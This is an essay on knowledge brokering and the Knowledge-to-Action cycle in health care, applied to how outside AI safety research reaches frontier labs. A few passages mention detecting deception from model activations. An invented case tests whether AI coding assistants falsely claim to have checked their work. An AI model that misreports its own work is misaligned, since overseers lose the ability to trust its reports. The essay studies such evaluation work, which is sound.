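# Knowledge brokers, boundary spanners and the Knowledge-to-Action cycle, and whether liaison roles carry safety research into frontier AI labs

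## The gap between research and practice, and the people who work in it

Knowledge brokers connect people who produce research with people who could act on it, and help the users apply what they learn. The role developed mostly in health care, where treatments backed by good evidence were reaching patients slowly or not at all, and some funders began to support people who would work between universities and hospitals. Similar roles exist in farming, education, environmental policy and industrial research. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has the same problem. Much of its research happens outside the few companies that build the most capable models, and for many of those models only the company itself can apply the findings.

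### The know-do gap

The know-do gap is the distance between what research has established and what practitioners do. The usual example is medicine. Graham, Logan and colleagues (2006), in *Lost in Knowledge Translation*, cited estimates by American and Dutch researchers that 30 to 45 per cent of patients were not receiving care in line with the scientific evidence, and that 20 to 25 per cent of the care provided was unnecessary or potentially harmful. These figures were already a few years old when the article appeared and do not describe medicine today, but they show that the gap includes both failing to give care that the evidence supports and giving care that it does not. Doctors were underprescribing statins to stroke patients, although several randomised trials had found that the drugs lower the risk of death and further illness, and were overprescribing antibiotics to children with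 coughs and colds.

Closing the gap does not always improve practice, because some research is wrong or goes out of date. Graham and colleagues cite a check on studies of cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults from 1945 to 1999. By 2000, about 60 per cent of the conclusions still held, 19 per cent were obsolete and 21 per cent were false. People who work between research and practice therefore have to judge the research as well as pass it on.

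Wilson, Lavis and colleagues (2010), in *Community-based knowledge transfer and exchange*, repeat four reasons from Lavis's earlier work why sound research goes unused. Research competes with many other considerations in a decision. Decision-makers may not value it. It may not be relevant to their question, and even when it is, it may be hard to use. Wilson and colleagues think a good strategy can address the last three problems directly, and that research will then compete better with other considerations. Their options are "push", in which producers send findings out; "pull", in which users look for research or build a prompt for it into their decisions; and "exchange", in which producers and users ask and answer questions together from the start.

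### Two communities

In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan named one explanation of the gap the "two-communities" theory. According to it, researchers and the users of research live in separate cultures with different languages, values and rewards, and neither group understands the other's world well.

*The in-between world of knowledge brokering* (Lomas, 2007) describes this gap in health care. Jonathan Lomas was then chief executive of the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, which funded both research and brokers, so he had a stake in the remedy. He wrote that researchers win grants and write for other researchers, while health managers advance by building consensus among the people they work with, using research as only one input. Each side also misunderstands the other's work. Researchers treat a decision as a single event, so they hand over their findings, wait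 for a verdict and complain when it seems irrational. Managers treat research as a ready-made product, then find that it does not fit their needs or is not available yet. Research and decision-making are both slow processes involving many people. Lomas wanted to connect them early through personal contact, so that research could help shape the consensus as it formed.

*Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews with public servants, argues that the theory of researchers and policy makers as two communities may be misleading. Some officials valued and used academic research more than others did, and the degree of contact between government and universities varied. The evidence comes from one country's civil service, but it complicates the case for liaison posts. A competent liaison should help if the problem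 is a divide between two cultures, but if some users are keen readers of research and others are indifferent, a liaison who works mainly with the keen readers will appear busy and change very little.

### What counts as using research

The field has no agreed vocabulary. Graham and colleagues studied 33 research funding agencies in nine countries and counted 29 terms for some part of the process of turning knowledge into action. The Canadian term is "knowledge translation", which the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's main funder of health research, defined in 2000 as "the exchange, synthesis and ethically-sound application of knowledge". Synthesis means pooling the studies on a question before acting on any one of them. Translation includes application, whereas dissemination ends once the findings are in circulation. Graham and colleagues built their Knowledge-to-Action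 framework to put these steps in order.

Uptake happens when research changes what practitioners decide or do. A hospital that emails its nurses a guideline on preventing bedsores has disseminated the guideline, but uptake begins when the nurses turn their patients more often because of it.

Research can also matter without changing a particular decision. The usual typology of research use goes back to Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* credits later scholars, including Pelz and Beyer, with developing it.

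- Instrumental use is research that changes a decision. A hospital reads a review of pressure-relieving mattresses and buys the type that did best.
- Conceptual use is research that changes how people think. Managers who had put falls on the ward down to careless patients read several studies and start to think about medication and lighting, though they have not yet altered anything.
- Symbolic use is research that people cite to support a decision they have already made. A director who has settled on closing a ward goes looking for a study that favours closure.

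Most people picture research use as instrumental, but instrumental use may be the exception. Carrie Conaway, whose jobs have all involved bringing research and policy closer together, recommends Weiss's 1977 article, which held that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. The existing counts conflict. *Revisiting interaction in knowledge translation* cites early work in which symbolic use was far more common than instrumental use. In the public health agencies of *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy*, staff who used research did so mainly conceptually, and instrumental use was more common than symbolic. Organisations may differ, but the categories are also hard to apply. *What are health professionals’ intentions toward using research and products of research* describes a study in which nurses could give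 clear examples of instrumental use but could not tell conceptual from symbolic. The difference between those two depends on what someone believed before reading the research, and few people write that down.

This makes liaison roles hard to evaluate. A count of changed decisions will miss slow shifts in how people see a problem, and a count of citations will include research cited to justify a decision already made, as with the director who had a ward to close. Both measures rely on the idea that evidence leads directly to decisions. *Conceptualising evidence-informed policymaking in European adult learning and education* notes that this idea has drawn criticism for years as too simple.

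### Brokers and boundary spanners

A knowledge broker is a person or body whose assigned job is to connect producers and users of research and help the users apply it. A boundary spanner is anyone who links their organisation to people outside it and carries information across, whether or not that is their job. Because boundary spanning depends on a person's contacts rather than their post, someone can do it for years without a manager noticing.

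A hospital pharmacist who has lunch every month with a former colleague at the university and comes back with news of trials is a boundary spanner. If the hospital gives her a day a week for this and asks her to help the wards act on what she learns, she is also a knowledge broker. An organisation can also appoint someone who has the title but none of the contacts. *Crowding at the frontier* (Haas, 2015), a review of more than 100 sources, cites cases in which people whom managers nominated to span a boundary failed to do so.

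Knowledge brokering involves more than telling people about research. The Canadian Health Services Research Foundation's *The Theory and Practice of Knowledge Brokering in Canada's Health System* (2003) gives the example of a researcher who takes her new findings to a health administrator, which is knowledge transfer. If she runs meetings twice a year between her research colleagues and the policy branch of a health ministry, she is brokering, because she brings together people who would otherwise have no dealings with one another.

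Haas draws the line differently, placing the broker outside both groups and the boundary spanner inside one of them. Few of the Canadian brokers would meet her definition, since Lomas reports that about 60 per cent of those in his foundation's network worked in the health system and about 30 per cent in universities. Her distinction still matters because it bears on trust. She cites research on open communities in which brokers were rather isolated and could suffer from a lack of trust, while boundary spanners had close-knit networks to rely on. Sociologists also use "broker" for a position in a network. In *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a broker is an intermediary between two parties with no direct link, whether or not brokering is the person's job.

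Researchers often use the terms "broker", "intermediary" and "boundary spanner" without defining them. Neal, Neal and Brutzman (2021), in *Research brokers, intermediaries and boundary spanners*, reviewed 277 articles from health, education and environmental research that used one of these terms, and found an explicit definition in only 37.2 per cent of 430 uses. Health researchers favoured "broker", education researchers "intermediary" and environmental researchers "boundary spanner". Someone looking for evidence about a planned liaison post should search for all three terms and check what the person in each study did.

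### Where the roles came from

Liaison work between researchers and practitioners is older than the terms now used for it. In 1906 the University of Wisconsin created an extension division to support liaison officers who linked local farmers with university researchers, and Lomas wrote a century later that such officers were still doing this work. Blake and Ottoson (2009), in *Knowledge utilization*, date the study of how people use knowledge to agriculture in the 1920s. Studies of industrial laboratories came next. By Haas's account, Allen introduced the term "technical gatekeeper", a person who gathers outside knowledge and spreads it among colleagues, in 1967, and Tushman introduced "boundary spanner" in 1977. "Knowledge broker" followed in the 1990s. The Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, which the federal government had endowed in 1997, consulted people across the country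 about brokering in 2002. In its December 2003 report, the foundation acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether brokering was effective. The people it consulted said that hardly anyone had "knowledge broker" in their job description, that this was unlikely to change, and that the foundation should support the activity more than the individual. The foundation went on to fund brokers anyway. According to NCCMT's *About the Registry*, the aim was to build links between researchers and decision-makers and increase the appropriate use of good research. By 2007 the foundation's network had more than 400 members, only a few of them full-time brokers.

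### The two sides in AI safety

The producers of AI safety research work in universities, non-profit organisations, government institutes and the safety teams of AI companies. The practitioners are the staff of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They include the engineers who choose training data and methods, the teams that test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, and the executives who decide whether to release it. An outside safety researcher works on AI safety but is not employed by a frontier lab. Uptake here means that a lab trains, tests, monitors or releases a model differently because of a piece of research. A reference to the research in a lab's safety documents could be a sign of uptake or of symbolic use.

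The two-communities account fits this field poorly. Researchers inside and outside the labs often come from the same university departments, publish at the same conferences and read each other's papers, and some move from one side to the other. The main divide is access to the labs' models. An outside researcher with a convincing training method cannot apply it to a lab's model, however well the two sides communicate, whereas a doctor who reads a convincing trial can prescribe the drug the next morning.

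There is also some reason to doubt that a common profession is enough. Katz and Tushman (1979), in *External Communication and Project Performance*, studied 345 professionals on 61 projects at the research and development site of a large American corporation. On one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks, the staff listed everyone they had spoken to about work. In 20 projects, at least one member ranked in the top fifth for contact both inside the department and outside the company. Technical-service projects, whose problems and jargon were specific to the firm, performed better with such a person. Projects closer to basic research performed worse with one, probably because their scientists could talk to outside scientists directly. This is a correlation from one company in the 1970s, but safety research seems to involve both kinds of work. Researchers elsewhere can understand a paper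 on how models mislead their overseers, but fitting its method into one company's training code, for a model that no outsider has examined, depends heavily on knowledge specific to that company.

Suppose a university group finds a way to detect deception from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The group can test the method on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but not on a model that a lab offers only through an online interface that returns text without the activations. So the group's paper reports results on models other than the one the lab sells. An engineer at the lab who likes the paper has to guess whether the result will carry over, rewrite the method for the lab's systems, find computing time, and check that the product does not become slower or less useful, probably with a release date coming up. Unless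 trying outside methods is part of somebody's job, people at the lab may discuss the paper without ever trying the method.

Lab secrecy also widens the gap. Outside researchers seldom know in detail how a lab trains its models or which failures worry its staff, so they cannot easily aim their work at the lab's real problems. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems or staff, are one attempt to address this. Without such an arrangement, a lab can try a method and then drop it or quietly adopt it, and the inventors may never hear. Some outside methods would no doubt fail on a frontier model, but neither the inventors nor the lab will find out which ones unless someone tests them.

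## Working through the Knowledge-to-Action cycle

The Knowledge-to-Action (KTA) framework splits the work of closing a know-do gap into two parts. In the knowledge creation funnel, people condense many studies into something a practitioner can use. In the action cycle, people in a particular hospital or company apply that product and check what happens. Graham and colleagues drew the cycle as a ring around the funnel. They wanted to clarify the field's vocabulary, but a liaison can also use the diagram as a work plan, because each phase should produce something a manager can ask to see.

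The phases of the cycle come from theories of planned action, which deal with deliberately changing how a group works. When the 2006 article appeared, Graham's group had found more than 60 such theories and was still reviewing them. *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice* (Field, Booth and colleagues, 2014) gives the number reviewed as 31, published from 1983 to 2006 and mostly interdisciplinary or from nursing. Graham's group kept the steps that the theories had in common. The cycle therefore reflects what theorists agreed on, but this method cannot show that planners who follow every step get better results.

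One Canadian project used the framework to guide cancer nurses' telephone work. Patients having chemotherapy or radiotherapy mostly live at home and call a nurse when they feel ill. The nurse has to judge, without seeing the patient, whether a fever or diarrhoea can wait. The pan-Canadian Oncology Symptom Triage and Remote Support (COSTaRS) group brought together researchers and nurses from eight provinces to write protocols for these calls, then tried to get three cancer programmes to use them.

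### The funnel

The funnel has three stages. Knowledge inquiry is the mass of primary studies, which vary in quality and can be hard to find. In knowledge synthesis, researchers appraise and combine these studies using explicit, repeatable methods, usually in a systematic review. The last stage produces tools such as practice guidelines and decision aids, which should be short and clear and ideally tell the reader what to do. At each stage, producers can tailor their work to its users by studying questions that users have raised or by wording the result for one audience. A broker brings those questions to the researchers and warns them early if a planned tool will not fit into a working day. The funnel succeeds only if the resulting tool both answers a question users have and is based on evidence.

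Guidelines on cancer symptoms were based on evidence but not written for telephone nurses, and the publicly available telephone protocols cited no evidence. *Development and Evaluation of Evidence-Informed Clinical Nursing Protocols* (Stacey, Macartney and colleagues, 2013) describes how the COSTaRS group addressed both problems for two symptoms, diarrhoea and fever in patients with too few infection-fighting white cells. The group began with five questions, including how to tell a high-risk patient from a low-risk one. Their search found 412 citations, of which they kept 13. Four raters scored each guideline with AGREE, a standard tool for judging how carefully a guideline was developed, and the scores for rigour ranged from 8 to 86 out of 100. The group dropped one guideline. The raters thought the weaker ones could still inform the layout of the protocols, but not their evidence. Two systematic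 reviews, on selenium and on Chinese medicinal herbs, scored 19 out of 22 for quality, but the group used neither because they didn't answer any of the five questions.

The group then agreed on a template with five steps. The nurse assesses how severe the symptom is, decides from the worst rating how urgently the patient needs care, reviews the patient's medicines, discusses self-care, and records the plan. Twelve practising nurses tried it. All found it readable and ten thought it had the right amount of information, but seven said it was not self-evident how to complete it. So the group knew before any rollout that nurses would need training. The finished set had 13 protocols drawn from 43 guidelines, with one to seven guidelines for each protocol.

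Graham and colleagues class practice guidelines as finished tools. A nurse on the telephone could not use them in that form, so the group had to repeat the last stage of the funnel for her. Anyone planning to disseminate a guideline should first check whether its intended readers can use it as it stands.

### From a problem to a local version

The action cycle starts when someone identifies a problem and selects research that bears on it. Graham and colleagues list these as two steps, and later users merge them, which gives the usual count of seven phases. Ward staff may start by noticing too many falls and then look for studies, or a manager may start with a new guideline and ask whether the ward already follows it. The phase should produce a measure of current practice and research that someone has checked for validity and relevance. A broker can find out what practitioners do now, which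 researchers tend to guess. Without that information, the team may be promoting a solution to a problem that practitioners do not have.

The COSTaRS team had measured current practice in two surveys, one of Ontario's outpatient cancer programmes and one of cancer nurses across Canada. *Managing symptoms during cancer treatments* (Stacey, Bakker and colleagues, 2012) drew on both. Nurses used symptom protocols inconsistently, often keeping them on the shelf for reference, and the set they cited most dated from 2004. The team also reviewed studies of cancer patients who went to emergency rooms with symptoms such as fever, infection and pain. Sixty per cent of those visits ended in admission to hospital and 17 per cent in death, so a nurse's mistake on the telephone could be serious.

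Next, practitioners decide whether the research suits their setting and adapt it to fit. Graham and colleagues borrow a remark from Michael Huberman, who studied how schools use research, that nobody uses research the way they use a can opener. This phase should produce a local version and a statement of what staff may not change. In the COSTaRS plan, programmes could alter a protocol's format and the way it linked to their computer systems, but its content had to stay consistent with the guidelines. In practice, the sites sought approval from their health-records departments, made pocket versions, and handed out the protocols with patients' telephone messages. A broker has to know the research well enough to say which parts make it effective. Adaptation has gone wrong if staff ignore a tool that nobody altered for them, or if they have cut out the useful part.

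### Barriers, and matching the remedy to them

Before promoting the local version, the team lists what might stop people using it and what already supports its use. Graham and colleagues sort the obstacles by whether they lie in the research itself, the people who would adopt it, or the setting. The COSTaRS team reversed the framework's order and assessed barriers before adapting the protocols, because it used the nurses' objections to help decide what to change. It planned to interview about 30 people at the three sites, including patients, and to send the nurses and their managers a questionnaire of about 50 statements.

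Stacey, Green and colleagues (2016) report in *Implementation of symptom protocols for nurses providing telephone-based cancer symptom management* that more than 85 per cent of nurses rated the protocols positively at the start, but between 64 and 80 per cent needed training. An article from the Oncology Nursing Society reports that only 28 per cent of nurses used any protocols, and 73 per cent agreed that they needed to know more about using them.

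Field and colleagues suspect that such assessments miss organisational barriers, because people may name only the barriers they feel able to influence, such as their own lack of knowledge, and leave out those that seem distant or hopeless. Staff may tell a broker they trust about the organisational barriers too. If every barrier listed is a lack of awareness, the team should probably ask again.

The list of barriers then guides the choice of interventions. Graham and colleagues use Lomas's 1993 distinction between diffusion (publishing findings and hoping people use them), dissemination (aiming a tailored message at an audience) and implementation (systematic efforts to get people to adopt something). Interactive teaching and outreach visits suit gaps in knowledge, skill or attitude. Organisational obstacles need other remedies, such as reminders, different paperwork, more staff, new equipment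 or a change in how people are paid. The resulting plan pairs each barrier with a remedy, and the broker's job is often to persuade a manager to pay for remedies other than training.

Methods for changing what health professionals do usually have modest effects. In their 2012 plan, Stacey and colleagues collected figures from systematic reviews on the size of the change: 11 to 22 per cent for educational meetings, 14.1 per cent for reminders, 10 per cent for local opinion leaders, and about 5 per cent each for audit with feedback, outreach visits and printed materials. Field and colleagues, citing other reviews, think that information given close to the moment of decision probably works better than teaching, but they call the evidence limited. Stacey and colleagues' figures leave this uncertain, since educational meetings did about as well as reminders.

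COSTaRS relied mainly on training. Its 22 workshops reached 85 to 97 per cent of the nurses they targeted, who were more confident afterwards about managing symptoms and using the protocols. An implementation plan fails when teams use training to address an obstacle that training cannot remove, such as a shortage of time, and it can keep failing for months while attendance stays high.

### Checking use and results

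Once the intervention is running, the team monitors use. It first has to decide what counts as use, then report how often people used the research as a share of the occasions when they could have, stating clearly what those occasions were. COSTaRS set its target in advance at 75 per cent of symptom calls. Researchers were to audit 100 randomly chosen calls at each site, from the third to the sixth month.

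Stacey and colleagues report that the audits found documented use in 11 to 47 per cent of calls, well below the target of 75 per cent. They also judged that uptake was similar to that in trials of other tailored interventions. The target was ambitious, since these methods usually change behaviour by 5 to 20 per cent. A broker who had reported only workshop attendance would have made the project look like a great success.

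A later project had a similar result. In 2016 a regional outpatient programme trained all its cancer nurses to use 15 COSTaRS guides. *Quality of telephone-based cancer symptom management by nurses* (Stacey, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) analysed 113 calls recorded eighteen months later. Sixty-six concerned a symptom that the guides covered, and nurses documented using a guide in a third of the calls. In the recordings, nurses discussed more than they wrote down, so some may have used a guide without noting it.

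When use is low, Graham and colleagues advise asking the intended users again whether they plan to use the research. The answers distinguish people who are unwilling from those who face barriers, including barriers that appeared only after the rollout. A broker is well suited to this task because they can ask without seeming to inspect anyone.

Outcomes need a separate evaluation, because people can use research faithfully and get no benefit. The team needs a measure of what the research was supposed to improve, and a comparison. In the 2020 study the researchers scored how well nurses managed the symptom in each call. On the recordings the average was 74 per cent with a guide and 69 per cent without. In the written notes the gap was wider, 73 against 58 per cent, perhaps because a guide prompts the nurse to write things down. Nurses chose whether to use a guide, so better nurses may have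 used one more often. The symptom resolved for 38 per cent of patients, 25 per cent got worse, and the outcome was unknown for a third. Those figures pool calls with and without a guide, so they cannot show whether the guides helped patients.

If use rises but measured outcomes stay flat, the research may be flawed, the adaptation may be poor, or the outcome measure may be too crude to detect a change. A broker can report this to the researchers, who might otherwise never learn that their finding did not produce the expected results in practice.

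### Keeping it in use

The barriers to continued use may differ from those at the start, as enthusiasm fades, trained staff leave, and the evidence goes out of date. Graham and colleagues recommend running the cycle again for this phase, reassessing the barriers and choosing new interventions to match. This phase should produce an owner and a schedule for review. The COSTaRS team planned monthly meetings where nurses would present calls in which the protocols had worked or failed. It also recruited nurses and managers from each site as research team members and expected them to act as knowledge brokers in their own organisations. The 2016 study concluded that sustained use requires both continuing support from leaders and organisational arrangements that fit the protocols.

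The group did maintain the tool itself. Stacey, Macartney and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Brief*, issued an update of the guides that October, twelve years after the implementation plan. Failure in this phase is easy to miss because the people who would notice a drop in use have often moved on to another project.

### Who has used the framework

Many authors cite KTA, but few have worked through it. Field and colleagues searched three databases for papers that cited the 2006 article up to mid-2013. They found 1,787 records, or 1,057 after removing duplicates and non-English papers. They then excluded 911, many of them reviews, commentaries or papers on other topics, which left 146 that claimed some use of the framework.

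| How the paper used KTA | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited it with little or no explanation | 62 | 43% |
| Took general inspiration from it | 39 | 27% |
| Used it to shape the project's design, without giving examples | 18 | 12% |
| Modified it or blended it with another framework | 17 | 12% |
| Built the design, delivery and evaluation around it | 10 | 7% |

All ten projects in the last row used the action cycle, and seven referred to the funnel. None reported applying every phase of the framework, and they covered sustaining use least. Eight of the ten took place in Canada, where the main funder of health research had adopted KTA to guide its grants, so some teams may have chosen the framework because it helped them get funding. Most of the ten relied on education, one used decision aids, and one, on physiotherapy for children with cerebral palsy, used knowledge brokers. One researcher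 did most of the screening, and teams often report less than they did, so the true number of full users may be somewhat higher than ten.

Later counts cover narrower fields, such as physical medicine and rehabilitation, where researchers had published 46 projects guided by the cycle by the end of 2019. *Trainee-led research using an integrated knowledge translation or other research partnership approaches*, a scoping review, sorted studies by the phase they addressed, whether or not they had used KTA. Thirty-four adapted knowledge to a setting, 30 identified a problem, 25 monitored use, and only one dealt with sustaining it. Field and colleagues found the same pattern of neglect. In *Knowledge mobilisation of rapid evidence reviews*, staff of the Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre, which was set up to put evidence into practice, explain that they built their process on KTA but that deadlines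 and the number of reports limited some of the steps.

### What the framework cannot do

KTA puts tasks in order but does not predict which projects will succeed. Implementation researchers often use Per Nilsen's typology, which distinguishes models that guide a process, frameworks that explain why an effort succeeds or fails, and frameworks for evaluating it. *Barriers and Facilitators in the Implementation of Digital, Blended, and Analog Evidence-Based Osteoarthritis Care* places KTA among the process models. The barriers phase therefore includes an instruction to assess barriers but little theory about which ones are likely. Some teams address this by adding a second framework. *Theory-based approach to developing an implementation plan*, which concerns a decision aid for prenatal screening, pairs KTA with the Theoretical Domains Framework, a list of 14 areas in which to look for obstacles,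 distilled from 33 theories of behaviour.

Ward, House and Hamer (2009), in *Developing a framework for transferring knowledge into action*, compared 28 models of knowledge transfer. They described many of the models as untested, with the exception of KTA, which people had tried using to plan and evaluate projects. But they pointed out that nobody had revised KTA in light of that experience, and that how well it explained the process was largely unknown. They classed KTA as cyclical, with one step leading to the next, whereas in their own framework the same kinds of activity can happen at once, in any order and more than once.

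Greenhalgh and Wieringa (2011) raised a deeper objection, arguing that the language of "knowledge translation" treats knowledge as an object that researchers hand to practitioners, and so neglects the judgement and experience practitioners bring to it. The KTA funnel seems open to this criticism, since it presents refined knowledge as ready for delivery. Thomas, Menon and colleagues (2014), in *Applications of social constructivist learning theories in knowledge translation for healthcare professionals*, agree that knowledge is not an object to be sent and received, but they judge KTA more favourably. They consider it the only framework in the field rooted in social constructivism, the view that people build their understanding through interaction with others, because it gives so much weight to interaction and local adaptation.

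The 2006 article gives more support to Thomas and colleagues. Graham and colleagues wrote that the boundary between funnel and cycle is fluid, that people may carry out the action phases in sequence or all at once, and that the phases can influence one another. They also counted experience as a form of knowledge alongside research. Bowen and Graham (2012), in *From knowledge translation to engaged scholarship*, went further, concluding that simple transfer is rarely effective and that the people who will use the research need to take part from the start. However, the 2006 article also allows researchers to confine themselves to the funnel and leave uptake to others, which is the parcel model in practice. A team that works this way can legitimately cite the framework, but it will probably build a tool that its intended users did not ask for.

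### A constructed case: an outside team's test

The following case is invented, numbers included. A university team suspects that AI coding assistants sometimes falsely tell users that they have checked their work. It writes 300 programming tasks in which the checking tool is broken, and scores whether the model's final report mentions this. The team hopes that a frontier lab's training team will run the test on its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training, and will change the training data if false reports become more common.

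These outside safety researchers can complete most of the funnel without help, but they can do only part of the work at the beginning and end of the action cycle, and very little in the middle.

| Stage or phase | Can outsiders do it alone? | Least help they need from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and synthesis | Yes, from published work | None, though unpublished lab results will be missing |
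| Tools and products | Mostly | An engineer to try the test and comment |
| Identify the problem, select knowledge | Half | Someone to say what the lab already tests |
| Adapt to the setting | No | Staff, or an outsider with employee-level access, to run it on lab systems |
| Assess barriers | In outline | Frank conversations with the training team |
| Select and implement interventions | Only teaching and documentation | A manager who can change the routine |
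| Monitor use | No | Records of when the test ran and what followed |
| Evaluate outcomes | In part | Results from before and after the change in training |
| Sustain use | In part | A named owner inside the lab |

The outsiders can build the test with open-weight models and try it on the lab's product through the public interface, but they still lack the equivalent of the twelve nurses. In an afternoon with one training engineer, they might learn that the output is in a form nobody at the lab can use, or that the test takes longer than the gap between checkpoints.

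Suppose the product gives a false report in 9 per cent of tasks. That figure measures what the model does, but the know-do gap also depends on what the lab is doing about it. The lab may already have a better test, or a fix in the model it is now training. The outsiders started from a finding rather than a problem the lab had raised. Graham and colleagues allow this, but somebody then has to check that the gap exists. A polite reply followed by silence would not show whether it does.

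The team can lose control of its method during adaptation. The training engineers want a faster version, so they cut the 300 tasks to 60. The measure stays the same but becomes much less precise. At a rate of 9 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 300 tasks and about 7 with 60, so a rise from 9 to 13 per cent could easily be noise. Another engineer adds a line to the instructions that warns the model about faulty tools. This seemingly harmless change ruins the test, because the model no longer has to notice and report the fault unprompted. The outsiders can list in advance what nobody may change, but they cannot foresee every shortcut. Someone with employee-level access who understood the method could catch the mistake the same day.

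The outside team would probably guess that the main barrier is that few people at the lab know about the test. The training team might give other reasons, some of them confidential, such as scarce computing time, a security review for outside code, or a worry that training against false reports will make the model timid about reporting real successes. The outside team is also limited in the remedies it can offer. It can give a talk and provide good documentation, but only the lab can make the test run automatically at every checkpoint and require someone to sign off on the result.

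Outsiders cannot monitor how the lab uses the test unless the lab shares its records. They could not tell from a mention of the test in a published safety document whether a bad result ever delayed or changed anything.

The outside team can take part again at the evaluation stage. When the lab releases its next model, they can rerun the test with tasks they have kept private, in case the original tasks ended up in the training data. A fall from 9 to 3 per cent would be good evidence that the product had improved in this respect, but it would not show that the test was the reason, since the lab may have changed many other things. To show that, the outsiders would need the lab's results from before and after the change in training data. To sustain use, they can keep writing new tasks as models outgrow the old ones, but nobody will run the new tasks if the engineer who ran the test moves to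 another team and no one takes over.

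## Deciding whether an intermediary is missing, and which kind

Managers who see good research going unused should find out why before they advertise for a broker, because a broker can remove some causes of non-use but can do very little about others. If a broker would help, the organisation still has to decide what that person should do day to day and whom they should work for.

### Why the research goes unused

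Practitioners may not use a piece of research because they do not know about it, do not trust it, have no version that works in their setting, lack access to something they need to apply it, or do not want it. This classification is the author's own and is untested. It overlaps with the reasons that Wilson and colleagues took from Lavis, but it groups the causes by what would remove them.

Lack of awareness is the easiest problem for a broker to fix, by finding the research and telling the people it concerns. For a simple finding, a well-aimed email may work as well for less money. A manager can check whether the intended users are unaware of the finding by asking them to describe it without prompting. If they can't, the underlying problem may be lack of interest, since people seldom look for research they have no reason to want. The manager can test this with little effort by explaining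 the research in person to five or six of them and asking a month later what they did with it. If they did nothing, a full-time broker who tells everyone else will probably get the same result.

Some users distrust the people behind the research, perhaps because a company paid for it or because the researchers have never worked on a ward. Regular personal contact can help, especially through a broker both sides respect. Other users doubt that the finding is true, or that it would hold where they work, and they may be right. A broker who can appraise research should check the finding and tell them the result honestly. If nobody has studied the users' setting, only a new test will settle the matter. A broker can arrange that test, but should not try to talk anyone out of a reasonable doubt.

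Research that people cannot use in their setting needs to be turned into a tool. Cancer nurses could not work from guidelines while on the telephone, and encouragement would not have helped until the COSTaRS group wrote its protocols. A broker can find out what form would suit the users, and can make the tool if they have the skill and time. Otherwise the organisation should probably hire a writer or programmer before a broker.

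Fixing a lack of access usually takes a rule or a contract. In a hospital, the missing item may be a drug the pharmacy does not stock. In AI safety, it is more often a model's internals, the training data, or the records of what a lab has already tried. A broker cannot grant access to these but can help negotiate the terms. The broker may also be the person who receives the access, so a lack of access also affects where the intermediary should work.

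Unwanted research typically has a downside for its users. A safety test can delay a product, and a treatment that shortens hospital stays can lower a hospital's income. Persuasion will not do much about these downsides, so somebody with authority has to require the change, pay for it, or stop rewarding people for avoiding it. The users may also have a good reason to refuse, such as a better test of their own, in which case the researchers should drop the idea. A broker can find out which is true and report back. If a manager tells the broker to promote the research regardless, the likely result is symbolic use.

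Several causes often operate at once, and the most visible one may matter least. In an invented example, a lab has 100 engineers who could use an outside test. Ninety have heard of it, 72 of those trust it, and 18 of those who trust it have a version that runs on their systems. All 18 will use the test if they have the access they need and want to run it. A broker who tells the remaining ten engineers about the test would raise the number of users to 20, if those ten respond as their colleagues did. A programmer who instead adapts the test to run for three-quarters of those who trust it would raise the number from 18 to 54. Similarly, most of the cancer nurses liked the protocols before the project began, but few used any.

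### People who may already be doing the job

Even when contact seems to be missing, an organisation may already employ someone who provides it. One way to find out is to record who talks to whom, as Allen and Cohen (1969) did in two research and development laboratories. They identified the people who supplied their colleagues with information, and found that these people either made more use of contacts outside the organisation or read more of the literature than others did.

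Allen later extended the work to more laboratories. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the people with the most internal contacts read more refereed journals than their colleagues, a difference that was statistically significant in nine of ten laboratories. They also had more regular informal contacts outside the organisation in all seven laboratories where Allen compared them. He called such people technological gatekeepers. In 1977 Michael Tushman described the same pattern in terms of boundary roles, which link a unit's internal network to outside sources. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Managing the Innovation Process* summarises his account as a two-step process, in which technical staff consult a well-connected colleague and that colleague talks to people outside.

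Katz and Tushman explain why outside information reaches a group in two steps. People who work together develop a shared vocabulary and assumptions, which make conversation quicker inside the group and harder with outsiders. A gatekeeper understands both ways of talking and can translate.

To see whether gatekeepers helped, Katz and Tushman asked nine managers at one company's laboratory to rate the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. Projects with and without a gatekeeper scored almost the same on average (4.70 and 4.53), but the results differed by type of work. Having a gatekeeper went with higher ratings among development projects, which combine known ideas into new products (a correlation of 0.51), and with lower ratings among research projects (−0.47). Technical-service projects, which improve existing products, did no better or worse with one. Katz and Tushman suggest that service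 work relies on mature technology that senior managers understand, so the ordinary hierarchy can bring in any information needed.

The groups were small, and only five of the 14 research projects had a gatekeeper. Causation could also run the other way, since a company may put its best-connected engineers on its most promising products. For a lab that wants to use outside safety research, the results suggest placing an intermediary with the teams that build and train models, since its safety researchers can probably talk to outsiders themselves.

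The gatekeepers also seemed to change how their colleagues dealt with outsiders. Among development and service projects, teams with more outside contact tended to get lower ratings if they had no gatekeeper and higher ratings if they had one, even after Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. They think gatekeepers coach their colleagues and help them interpret what outsiders tell them. If so, an organisation that judges an intermediary only by the information they personally pass on will underrate them.

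Most gatekeepers were project supervisors, but being a supervisor was not enough to do the job. In development and service projects whose supervisor was not a gatekeeper, the more the supervisor talked to outsiders, the lower the managers rated the project. *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* (Katz and Tushman, 1981) followed up the same laboratory about five years later. Eleven of its 15 gatekeeping supervisors had moved into higher management, one had moved up a separate ladder for technical staff, and three had left. An organisation that relies on an informal gatekeeper can therefore lose that person from the project by promoting them.

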